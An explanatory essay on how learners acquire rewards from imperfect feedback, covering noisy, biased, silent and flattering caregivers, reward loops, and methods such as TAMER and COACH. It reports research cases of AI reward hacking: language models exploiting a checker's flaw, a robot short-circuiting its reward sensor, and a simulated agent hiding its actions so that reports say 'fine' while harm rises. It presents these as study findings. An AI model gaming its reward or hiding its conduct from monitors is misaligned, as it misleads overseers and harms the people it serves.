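These learners did not face the problem that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave their learners. The points were still available after the expert left, so the learners could find out by experience whether they had been right. They took an estimate of value from the expert and did not need an internal model of the reward itself. A child learning which shelf the biscuits are on is in a similar position. But if she is learning to be tidy, her parents' reactions may be the only sign of whether she has got it right, and watching them tidy will not replace those reactions unless she also comes to want what they want.

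Keßler and colleagues report no human data, and the evidence that people use value shaping is ambiguous. They took the idea from a 2020 study by Najar and colleagues, in which people chose repeatedly between two pictures that paid money with different probabilities. Between their own choices, participants sometimes saw which picture another person chose, but not what that person won. They then became more likely to choose that picture themselves, as if seeing someone choose it had made it more valuable. Rigoli points out that participants may instead have concluded that the other person knew which picture paid better. In that case, they had learned a way to get money and had not come to value anything new.

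## What sparse, noisy and biased feedback does to the learned reward

The caregiver in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid world watched every step the learner took and judged each one correctly. Real parents get tired and distracted, and some praise the wrong things. Some of these failings only slow learning, but others leave the learner with a wrong idea of what is good, however long the feedback continues.

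### Random mistakes

Suppose a caregiver says "good" or "bad" after each thing the learner does, and the learner records 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". The target value is the verdict the caregiver intends, but a random share e of the verdicts are reversed. Over many verdicts, a good act averages 1 − e and a bad act averages e, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. If three in ten verdicts are wrong, good acts average 0.7 and bad acts 0.3. If half are wrong, both average 0.5 and the learner can't use the verdicts to tell good acts from bad.

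A smaller gap takes more verdicts to detect. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that an average of n verdicts misses its long-run value by t or more in a given direction to at most exp(−2nt²). The learner misjudges an act when the average falls on the wrong side of 0.5, which takes an error of (1 − 2e)/2. Substituting this for t gives a chance of at most exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2), so the number of verdicts needed for a given level of confidence grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

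| Share of wrong verdicts (e) | Gap (1 − 2e) | Verdicts needed, compared with e = 0 | Verdicts per act for at most a 5% chance of misjudging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 600 |

The last column gives cautious estimates of how many verdicts a child needs. With no mistakes, one verdict is enough. At e = 0.1, three verdicts bring the chance of misjudging an act below 3%, so a parent who gets one verdict in ten wrong hardly slows the child's learning. But the number needed does rise steeply near e = 0.5, and if a parent gets four in ten wrong, learning may take far longer than childhood lasts.

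The same factor appears when the learner has to plan ahead. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved that a standard planning method needs at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. Their method first corrects for the errors by replacing each verdict with (observed − e)/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.3, "good" then counts as 1.75 and "bad" as −0.75. A good act averages 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 and a bad act averages 0, which are their true rewards.

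This correction matters when the learner weighs a reward against a penalty, though the learner can rank the two acts without it, since 0.7 is already more than 0.3. In the grid world, reaching the green square earned 0.4 and each forward step carried a penalty of 0.045. If 30% of the caregiver's responses were wrong, reaching the square would earn on average only 0.16 more than any other step, and a learner that did not correct the averages would walk no more than three squares for it.

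To make the correction, the learner has to know the error rate e. An average of 0.7 could come from a good act and a caregiver who is wrong 30% of the time, or from an act worth 0.75 and a caregiver who is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that assumes e is 0.3 when it is 0.1 will score good acts at 1.5 and bad ones at −0.5, doubling the real gap. Wang and colleagues estimate e from repeated verdicts on the same act, by taking the majority verdict as correct and counting the exceptions. This works only if the act always deserves the same verdict and the majority is right. On five Atari video games, learners using this estimate scored on average 84.6% higher than uncorrected learners at a 10% noise rate and 80.8% higher at 30%. The correction did not always help, and in *Seaquest* it lowered the score at 30% noise. Corrected verdicts also vary more than true rewards, so the learner still needs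 the extra data.

Missed praise and false praise need not be equally common. If the caregiver fails to praise a share m of good acts and wrongly praises a share k of bad ones, the gap is J = 1 − m − k. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies this to language models that learn from an automatic checker, which marks each answer right or wrong. In its simplified model, the probability p of a bad answer changes at the rate

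dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive until learning is complete, so J alone decides the direction. Bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. At zero the model drifts.

On this account, noise affects how fast a learner improves but not where it ends up. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such training and found this roughly right, with exceptions. One language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. False praise also did more harm than missed praise in an experiment on writing code with J at 0.3.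 The score was 14.6 when the mistakes were mostly false praise and 16.0 when they were mostly missed praise, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker. Training runs also end at some point, so a learner slowed by noise may run out of time to catch up.

### Errors that lean one way

If verdicts scatter around the right value with variance v, the average of n verdicts has an expected squared error of v/n. Doubling the data therefore halves the squared error, which cuts the typical error by only about 30%. If the verdicts are also biased by an amount b, the expected squared error is b² + v/n, and more data reduces only the v/n term.

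In the earlier example, a father's intention made toys in boxes worth 6 and toys under the bed worth 5. Suppose the girl has two grandmothers who score toys under the bed each evening. One is erratic, and her scores scatter around 5 with a typical error of 4. The other likes a clear floor and always gives 7. After one evening, the erratic grandmother's score has an expected squared error of 16, against 4 for the other's. After four evenings, the average of her scores is as accurate as the other's, and after 64 it is typically within about 0.5 of the truth. The consistent grandmother's scores are still 2 too high, which is enough to make the bed look better than the boxes.

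The bias is harmful here because it favours one act over another. If a grandmother added 2 to every score, the acts would stay in the same order.

Bias does more damage when the learner can seek it out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker marked arithmetic answers correctly, except that it also accepted wrong answers with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the trained model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time. The size of the drop depended on how much more reward the model got by using the feature than by answering without it, multiplied by how often it had used the feature before training. Likewise, the girl has to push something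 under the bed once before she can find out that her grandmother likes it.

### Silence

Most of what a child does gets no response, and the effect depends on how she interprets the silence. Suppose the caregiver in the grid world would give 0.4 for reaching the green square, but responds only one time in ten. A learner that counts silence as zero comes to value the square at 0.04. Each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045, so the learner would not take even the last step onto the square. The eight-step walk from corner to corner would be worthwhile only if the caregiver responded more than nine times in ten.

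This is another case of the shrinking gap, in which the caregiver praises one good act in ten and no bad acts. If the learner knew the share of occasions on which the caregiver responds, it could correct its average by dividing by that share. It is simpler to treat silence as missing data, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner does once its caregiver has left, and average only the responses. The average is then 0.4 from the first response onwards, although the learner has to reach the square ten times, on average, to get a response.

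Treating silence as missing data works only if whether the caregiver responds doesn't depend on the quality of the act. If a father speaks only when he is pleased, his daughter hears only praise and can't learn from it that leaving toys on the floor is worth less. If she counts his silence as zero instead, uneven attention biases what she learns. A father who looks into the bedroom half the time and into the kitchen one time in ten will make tidying the bedroom seem five times as valuable as tidying the kitchen, even if he values both equally.

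### A mother that judges only what the child does

Feedback can also be accurate and frequent but cover too little. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained one neural network, the "mother", to raise another, the "child". The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh argues that a network must first learn to care, as a child does.

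In Balogh's simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and the child has two steps to serve each request. The water may be poisoned, but the child can replace it before serving it. The child also earns a reward for working on its own task. An action's target score depends on what happens to the person who asked. It is 0 if the person is poisoned, 0.2 if the request is missed, and 1 if no harm is done. The child learns from the mother a measure that scores every action on this scale, and uses this measure, a kind of internal reward model, to rule out actions. The child may take only actions that score at least 0.5, unless there are none, and it chooses among those by its own reward.

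The mother also had to learn these grades. Balogh first weighted the mother's training by how often the child currently chose each action, so rarely chosen actions hardly counted. The visible error fell to 10⁻⁶, but the error over all combinations of situation and action was 13–27%. The discrepancy disappeared when Balogh also trained the mother on actions the child had not chosen.

A father who comments only on what his daughter does may run into the same problem. If she always puts her toys in the boxes, he never tells her whether they can go under the bed. This does no harm until the boxes are full. Until then, he can't tell from her behaviour that she doesn't know.

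Feedback can also come too early. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on the child's own task deserves a 0.2, because it leaves only one step, which is too few to replace the water and serve it. A judge who looks only at the current step would give it a 1, because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. When Balogh trained the measure on step-by-step verdicts, it permitted this delay in every run, from the first step after the mother left, and more verdicts of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake.

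### Later influences

A child that has left its mother keeps learning from others. Balogh calculated how much bad feedback the measure could receive before harmful actions scored as acceptable. Suppose a new source gives every action a 1 and supplies a share f of the feedback the measure learns from. An action with a proper grade of g then settles at a score of (1 − f)g + f. A missed request, with g = 0.2, reaches the 0.5 threshold when f is 0.375. Poisoning, with g = 0, is a more serious wrong and reaches it only when f is 0.5.

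Simulations matched these figures. With f at 0.25, the score for poisoning rose from 0 to 0.25 and no decision changed. The measure began to permit missed requests after 27 updates with f at 0.40, and after 11 with f at 0.55. Wrong choices became more frequent than one in a thousand only 129 to 535 steps after the measure had failed, because the child's policy first had to learn which wrong choices the measure now permitted. Watching only the child's behaviour would not have revealed the failure during that time.

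The threshold exists because the child compares each score with a fixed cut-off. Uniform approval does not change the ranking of the actions for any f below 1, so it would not affect a learner that simply took the highest-scoring action. Feedback that praised harmful actions in particular could still mislead such a learner.

In another test, Balogh gave the mother a faulty rule, too cautious in one place and too lax in another. The child kept both faults if its measure stayed fixed after the mother left, but corrected both if the measure kept learning from what happened to other people. When the measure also learned from the child's own reward, the child corrected the excessive caution but exploited the laxity in four of five runs, as one would expect if the caution hurts the child and the laxity benefits it.

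It also mattered whether the child learned from outcomes or from reports of them. Balogh added an action that let the child hide what it was doing, and made the report always say "fine". A child that learned from the reports came to hide on nearly every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reported harm was zero. A child that learned from the actual state of the person asking for water caused only the unavoidable harm.

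These results all come from a very small world that Balogh had described completely in advance. The child received a fixed list of what counts as harm, and every action in every situation fell into one of 27 types. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the child could still, under its measure, work on its own task with two steps left, although the one step remaining after that was enough to serve only one of them.

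### Evaluators who flatter

A learner with several caregivers might hope that their mistakes cancel out. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when most of them err in the same direction. In their model, the feedback from evaluator i is

rᵢ = R* + bᵢ + εᵢ

where R* is the true reward, which the learner never sees, bᵢ is the evaluator's bias and εᵢ is random noise. Truthful evaluators have a bias near zero. Sycophantic ones reward whatever the learner already prefers, and adversarial ones penalise what is truly good.

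A learner that becomes good at earning evaluators' approval will almost always choose the action they like best on average. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if this action is worse than the best one by an amount Δ, the learner loses at least TΔ over T steps, less a correction that grows more slowly than T. They call this objective decoupling. The biased grandmother's problem is an example of it, and a more efficient learner only settles on the wrong action sooner.

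Their remedy gives the learner a few reliable checks for deciding which evaluators to trust. All evaluators start with equal weight, and the learner trains on the weighted average of their feedback. On about one step in ten, it also sees a trustworthy value z. It then multiplies each evaluator's weight by exp(−η|y − z|), where y is that evaluator's report and η sets how sharply a discrepancy lowers the weight. Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased, their reports are further from z by 1 than the truthful evaluators' reports, and η is 0.5. The biased group starts with four times the truthful group's weight, but has less than a hundredth of it after 12 checks, or about 120 steps.

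Ghasemi and Crowley tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 20, lava worth −50 and a square of "candy" that was actually worth −0.1. Eight in ten evaluators reported 10 for the candy and −1 for the lava. Learners that used the mean or the median of the reports went to the candy. The learner with checks stepped into the lava and found that most evaluators had understated the danger. It then stopped trusting them and learned to reach the goal.

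The check covered only the lava, and it exposed the false reports about candy only because the same evaluators lied about both. Evaluators who were honest about lava and lied only about candy would have passed. Ghasemi and Crowley state the assumption their method depends on, which is that truthful evaluators agree with the checks better than biased ones do. This may not hold for caregivers, since a parent who is strict and accurate about road safety may still flatter a child's drawings.

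In a second test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop even though 80% of its evaluators rewarded standing still. The check in this test was the true reward, which the robot received on a tenth of its steps. Ghasemi and Crowley did not report how well it would have learned from those steps alone.

The third test had ten evaluators and a choice among ten options. It included the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree with one another. This method worked best when 20% of the evaluators were biased but failed once most were. The learner with checks still succeeded when 80% were biased, but every method failed at 100%. Ghasemi and Crowley write that their learner then distrusts everyone, but because the procedure rescales the weights to add up to 1, it can only shift trust from one biased evaluator to another.

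They also let biased evaluators adapt to regain influence, and the evaluators had to become nearly truthful to do so. The proof allows a bias of up to twice the checks' typical error to go unpunished. If a girl is choosing between boxes worth 6 and the bed worth 5, checks with a typical error of 0.6 would let through a bias of 1.2, which is enough to reverse her choice.

The false rewards on the grid and for the robot were fixed in advance, even though they were described as flattery. A real flatterer praises whatever the learner likes, as chatbots do when they agree with their users, and changes the praise when the learner's tastes change.

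### What no learner can work out alone

The reliable checks require an extra assumption about where the truth can be found. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and from then on observes the maximum reward there.

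Their central proof compares two worlds with identical feedback but opposite rewards. Suppose a girl's father praises her whenever the floor is clear. In one world, a clear floor is worth 1, an untidy one 0, and her father is honest. In the other, the values are reversed and he always says the opposite of the truth. She hears the same words in both worlds, so she behaves the same way in both. If she tidies on a share x of T evenings, she earns xT in the first world and (1 − x)T in the second. These add up to T, so in one of the worlds she loses at least half of what she could have earned. In general, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no learner's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst learner.

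Flipped verdicts have the same symmetry, since a caregiver who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 30% of the time if the learner knows which one it has. In practice everyone assumes that caregivers are right more than half the time, and Wang and colleagues' majority vote depends on that assumption too.

Treating reward as evidence about the true value, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, is not enough to overcome misleading feedback. Everitt and colleagues consider an ideal learner that does this, weighing every hypothesis about which states might be corrupt. They construct cases in which at most two states give false readings, yet the learner loses about 99% of the available reward if there are 100 doubtful states. Such a learner can discount misleading signals only if it has information about which ones are misleading.

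A learner without better information can limit the damage by being less greedy. Everitt and colleagues analyse a learner that picks at random among the states that look good and then stays in the one it picked. In the earlier example of a hundred evening activities, the girl chose the same worthless one every night because it looked best. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and she instead picks at random from the ten that look best, she has a nine in ten chance of something worth at least about 0.9, so she loses at most 19% on average. The method depends on having many good options and few that only look good.

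With better information, the learner can find out about a state without being in it. The robot cannot trust what it observes in the shower, but in the kitchen it could ask someone whether showering is a good idea. In the mathematical version, the learner in one state may receive a report about another, or a blank if no report is available. If at most q states distort the reports, the learner can work out the true reward of any state on which it has reports from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. The first condition resembles Ghasemi and Crowley's reliable checks, and the second resembles a majority vote, since accurate reports outnumber distorted ones.

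Everitt and colleagues note that people learn their values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements, and they expect combining sources to be safest. The guarantee, however, covers only errors that depend on where the learner is when it receives a report. If a father wrongly believes that toys belong under the bed, he will say so in every room, so asking him in more places will not reveal the mistake.

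## How adults reward and punish a learner

Feedback can mislead a learner even when the caregiver is honest and makes no mistakes. Suppose a father says "well done" each time his daughter puts a toy in its box, meaning that this is the right thing to do with a toy. But if she treats his praise as something to collect, she can get more of it by tipping the box out once it is full and starting again. What she learns depends on what he means by his praise and on whether she understands it that way.

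### Two readings of a reward

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two hypotheses about what people mean by the rewards and punishments they give. According to the reinforcement hypothesis, teachers provide pleasant and unpleasant experiences and expect the learner to seek out the pleasant ones. According to the communication hypothesis, they use these experiences to tell the learner which actions are correct. When parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, they may hope he will see the toilet as a source of sweets or take the sweets as a sign that he did the right thing. The hypotheses overlap, since a reward works as a sign of approval partly because it is pleasant, and few people would think of using an electric shock to mean "correct".

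Ho and colleagues described the kind of learner that each sort of teaching would suit. A reward-maximising learner values an action by the feedback it brings now and later:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here fₜ is the teacher's response to action aₜ in state sₜ, from −1 for the harshest punishment to 1 for the best reward. The maximum is over everything the learner might do afterwards. In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest Q.

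An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about π*, the policy the teacher wants it to learn. It starts with a probability for each policy the teacher might have in mind and updates these with Bayes' rule after a history h of actions and responses:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

It then picks the action that is most likely to be correct:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Σ P(a | π*, s) P(π* | h)

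The sum is over all possible π*, and P(a | π*, s) is 1 if π* recommends action a in state s and 0 otherwise.

In the version Ho and colleagues programmed, the likelihood of a response f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. Each response therefore multiplies the odds that the action is correct by e^(2f). If praise counts as 0.5, one word of praise multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and three words turn even odds into about 20 to 1. A scolding of −0.5 cancels one word of praise, and silence leaves the odds unchanged. The learner never adds up praise from different steps, so it has no reason to go back to collect more praise.

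### Positive reward cycles

The two learners behave alike when there is only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, but they can differ when a task takes several steps. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step along the garden path towards the house. An action-signalling dog works out that it should follow the path, and goes in. A reward-maximising dog may keep running back a few steps and coming forward again, because the biscuits stop at the door. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain:

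F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0

where F is the feedback for moving from one state to the next. The owner can remove the cycle by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

Ho and colleagues tested teachers on a three-by-three map of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The longest loop goes up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. If a teacher praises every correct step (0.5), including the step out of the garden, and scolds every wrong one (−0.5), one trip round the loop earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If entering the house earns a treat worth 1, a dog that goes straight there collects 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, while one that goes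 round the loop first collects 3.5, ignoring discounting.

People who mean their feedback as reinforcement should avoid creating such loops, or should remove them once a learner starts exploiting them.

### Feedback on single moves

In the first experiment, 39 adults working online helped train 24 virtual dogs to go into the house by staying on the path and out of the garden. Each dog made one move, and together they covered every possible move on the map. After each move, participants set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5), to a few treats (1).

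Participants then said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to nothing. Of the participants, 25 thought a dog would like two scoldings followed by two words of praise, but only 16 thought it would like a shock followed by a biscuit. Ho and colleagues counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find it attractive. Walking back and forth between two path tiles counted if both moves earned a reward, since there was no punishment to weigh. By this standard, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one positive reward cycle. The longest loop earned an average of 1.20, so it would have been worth taking even if the effort of each of its six steps had subtracted nearly 0.2 from the reward.

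Most participants used one of two teaching styles. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Sixteen rewarded any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished any move into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this state training. State training creates even easier loops, since a dog can earn praise at every step by walking back and forth along the path. Most of the state trainers had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they do not seem to have misunderstood it.

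State training doesn't fit either hypothesis well. An action-signalling learner would take praise for a backward step to mean that going backward was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that the participants who used it may have been teaching the dogs to stay on the path first, or may have assumed that a dog sees path and garden as two kinds of place. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reinforcement than for communication about individual actions. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues had earlier grouped the same participants slightly differently and found only one whose feedback suited a reward-maximising learner.

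The scale mixed shocks and biscuits, which look like reinforcement, with scolding and praise, which look like communication, and this might have confused people. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical responses (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and the other half could give only mild or strong scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 participants in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

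People might still have meant their rewards as incentives and failed to foresee the loops. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. The questions about dogs' preferences do not rule this out, because judging a sequence on a list is easier than noticing that one's own feedback creates it.

### Teaching a learner that changes

In a second set of experiments, participants trained a single dog over several simulated days. The dog followed a fixed script, although participants believed they were teaching it. It wandered at first, followed the route perfectly on days six and seven, and went round the longest loop on day eight. The 37 participants rewarded correct steps a little less as the dog improved, but they still gave the loop an average reward of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 participants, the dog had seven perfect days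 in a row before it went round the loop. These participants gave the loop an average reward of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

Ho and colleagues point out that correct steps on the path still earned rewards, that other loops may have remained, and that participants could easily have kept this loop from earning a net reward. Even so, the decline suggests that feedback to 24 unfamiliar dogs overstates how much people reward a learner they have been teaching for a while.

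The learners in the third set actually learned from the feedback. Four kinds were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. Two of the reward-maximising kinds could plan with a map of the tiles, and the other two learned by trial and error. Each participant taught one learner for ten simulated days of up to ten steps each, expecting a bonus that depended on how well the learner would do alone afterwards. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 participants each. The learner was a dog in two versions, and in the other it was Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

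In all three versions, participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path or the wooden floor, but only the action-signalling learners reliably finished the task. The reward-maximising learners went in loops to collect more praise. Those that could plan with a map finished less often than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. Reward-maximising learners could still be taught the task. Simulated teachers succeeded with all six kinds of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backward or into the garden.

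The participants reduced their praise for intermediate steps no more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones. If they had meant their rewards as incentives, they should have cut this praise once a learner began to exploit it. In one version, they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners with a map than to those without one. Ho and colleagues relate this persistence to studies of revenge, in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if that person showed they had understood the message.

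This partly answers the objection about foresight, because participants now watched the loops happen. But each participant saw at most a hundred steps, and someone who couldn't tell why the dog kept turning back had no reason to praise it less, whatever they had meant by the praise.

### What a loop does to an internal reward model

If a learner like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's stored these participants' feedback, learned to predict it perfectly, and went on maximising the predicted total after they left, it would keep going round the loop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's undertrained learner also went in circles, but only because its internal model was inaccurate. Here the feedback itself rewards going in circles, so more of it would not solve the problem. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver avoided this by rewarding only arrival at the green square, whereas most participants in these experiments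 rewarded steps along the way.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about what is valuable. In one of their examples, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. Allen does not care for such sentences at first, but he keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, because he now finds them satisfying. If he had only wanted the praise, we would expect him to stop once the mentor was no longer reading.

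The example shows that Allen is doing more than collecting praise, but it doesn't show that he has worked out what his mentor meant. A learner whose internal model only predicted praise would also keep writing short sentences. The two explanations predict different behavior when praise is a poor guide to what the mentor wants. If the mentor praised every sentence the learner shortened, a learner who only predicted praise might write long sentences in order to shorten them.

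### TAMER and the short-sighted learner

Engineers met the same problem when they let people train computer programs, and one solution was to stop the program from looking ahead. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, in which a person watches a program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns Ĥ(s, a), a prediction of the person's verdict on action a in state s. After each verdict h, it adjusts the prediction in proportion to the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). It then takes the action with the highest predicted verdict:

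a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER ignores possible future rewards because an attentive person has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. On the tile next to the house, a TAMER dog compares the likely feedback for going in and for turning back. It goes in if it predicts more approval for doing so, regardless of how much praise it could collect by going round again.

The program's internal reward model, Ĥ, treats a lack of feedback as missing data. In fast tasks, the program spreads each reward or punishment over several recent actions to allow for the person's reaction time.

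In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines per game, while none of the other learning methods cleared more than about five. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines, but only after thousands of games. The result is now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that people could teach a program quickly with just two keys.

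Knox and Stone later tested how far ahead such a learner should look (*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2014). People trained a simulated robot to reach a goal at least 19 steps away on a grid of 30 squares. The robot did best when it gave little weight to future rewards, and its performance collapsed as the discount factor approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% had created positive reward cycles, which suggests that these cycles are not limited to the nine-tile garden.

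A drawback of short-sightedness is that the learner finds out which steps a person likes but not what they are for. If something blocks the usual route, a TAMER program has no feedback to guide it along another, whereas a learner that has learned the goal and can plan may find a way round. Knox and Stone got far-sighted learners to work, with a discount factor of 0.99, by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal instead of ending the task. It could then earn more rewards, so it lost nothing by finishing. Similarly, the girl has less reason to tip out her toys if her father has another enjoyable task ready for her when she finishes. Sending the robot back to the start worked less well when it mostly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many practical learning methods do.

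### COACH and praise for improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. TAMER's predictions are less useful when feedback varies in this way. The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. They described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8 for a bad dog, −18.3 for an alright dog and −10.8 for a good one.

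MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and then behaving as usual. The table shows what a father would say, according to this account, if he valued toys in boxes at 6, toys under the bed at 5 and toys on the floor at 0.

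| What his daughter usually does | Response to boxes | Response to under the bed | Response to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves toys on the floor | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Puts them under the bed | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Puts them in boxes | 0 | −1 | −6 |

Adults warmly praise a child for putting her toys under the bed if she usually leaves them on the floor, but mildly criticize her for it once she usually puts them in the boxes. Once she uses the boxes every night, adults give her no praise for doing so, which may be one reason why teachers' rewards decline as a learner improves.

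If a child stores her father's responses as rewards, she can end up preferring the wrong action. Suppose she usually leaves her toys on the floor, and earns 5 the first time she puts them under the bed. Once that is her habit, she puts them in the boxes instead and earns 1. She would then rank the bed above the boxes, although her father was sincere both times and has always preferred the boxes.

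MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH that avoids this mistake because it does not store rewards at all. Each response f directly changes the parameters θ of the learner's policy:

Δθ = αf∇log π(a | s)

where α sets the speed of learning and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same rule with f limited to −1, 0 and 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version which also credits earlier actions converges if feedback equals the advantage.

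In a 2017 test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. MacGlashan and colleagues also built a scenario in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single, weaker one. This lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers trained the robot, so the test does not show how well the methods would work for ordinary users.

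The advantage only partly explains the data on people. An alright dog that took its usual route was doing no better or worse than before, so it should have scored about zero instead of −18.3. Participants may have compared the dog with what they wanted as well as with its past behaviour. The data are also hard to reconcile with the strict action-signalling model, in which a learner would take praise for the formerly bad dog to mean that the longer route was correct.

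COACH also leaves the learner without an internal reward model, so once the caregiver has gone, the learner is in the same position as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's frozen learners. To work out an action's value from such comparisons, a learner would have to add back what the caregiver expected, since Q = A + V. Teachers' expectations seem fairly accurate. In the experiments with the scripted dog, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated at about 0.95 with its actual ability. However, the learner can only guess what those expectations are.

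### How people picture the learner

People who use rewards to communicate must assume that the learner can understand them. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of a learning program and studied how they thought it worked. They interviewed nine people and then gave questionnaires to 34 more. Observers readily described the program's goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Some inferred that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although it was not rewarded for safety. Observers who think of a simple program in this way might well expect it to understand a message. But these participants gave the program no feedback, and the interviewers had asked what was going on in its "brain", which may have encouraged such answers.

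Engineers still disagree about what to do with human feedback, though fewer of them now treat it as an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward and COACH as one that guides the learner's policy. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single piece of feedback can have several meanings. It may concern one action, a mistaken idea of the goal, a general preference or how much help the person wants. When a father says "no" as his daughter pushes a toy under the bed, he may mean that the toy doesn't belong there or that it is too late to tidy up, and she would learn a different reward in each case.

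### From virtual dogs to real children

The participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments were all adults, who taught virtual dogs or a virtual boy, Alex, on the same nine-tile map. The results for Alex were much like those for the dogs, but participants knew that he was not a real child. They lost nothing by giving treats, and the shocks hurt nobody. They also had to respond to every move, if only by choosing "do nothing", whereas caregivers don't comment on most of what a child does. A mother who speaks up only when all the toys are away creates no loop, even if she would have praised every step when asked to rate it on a slider.

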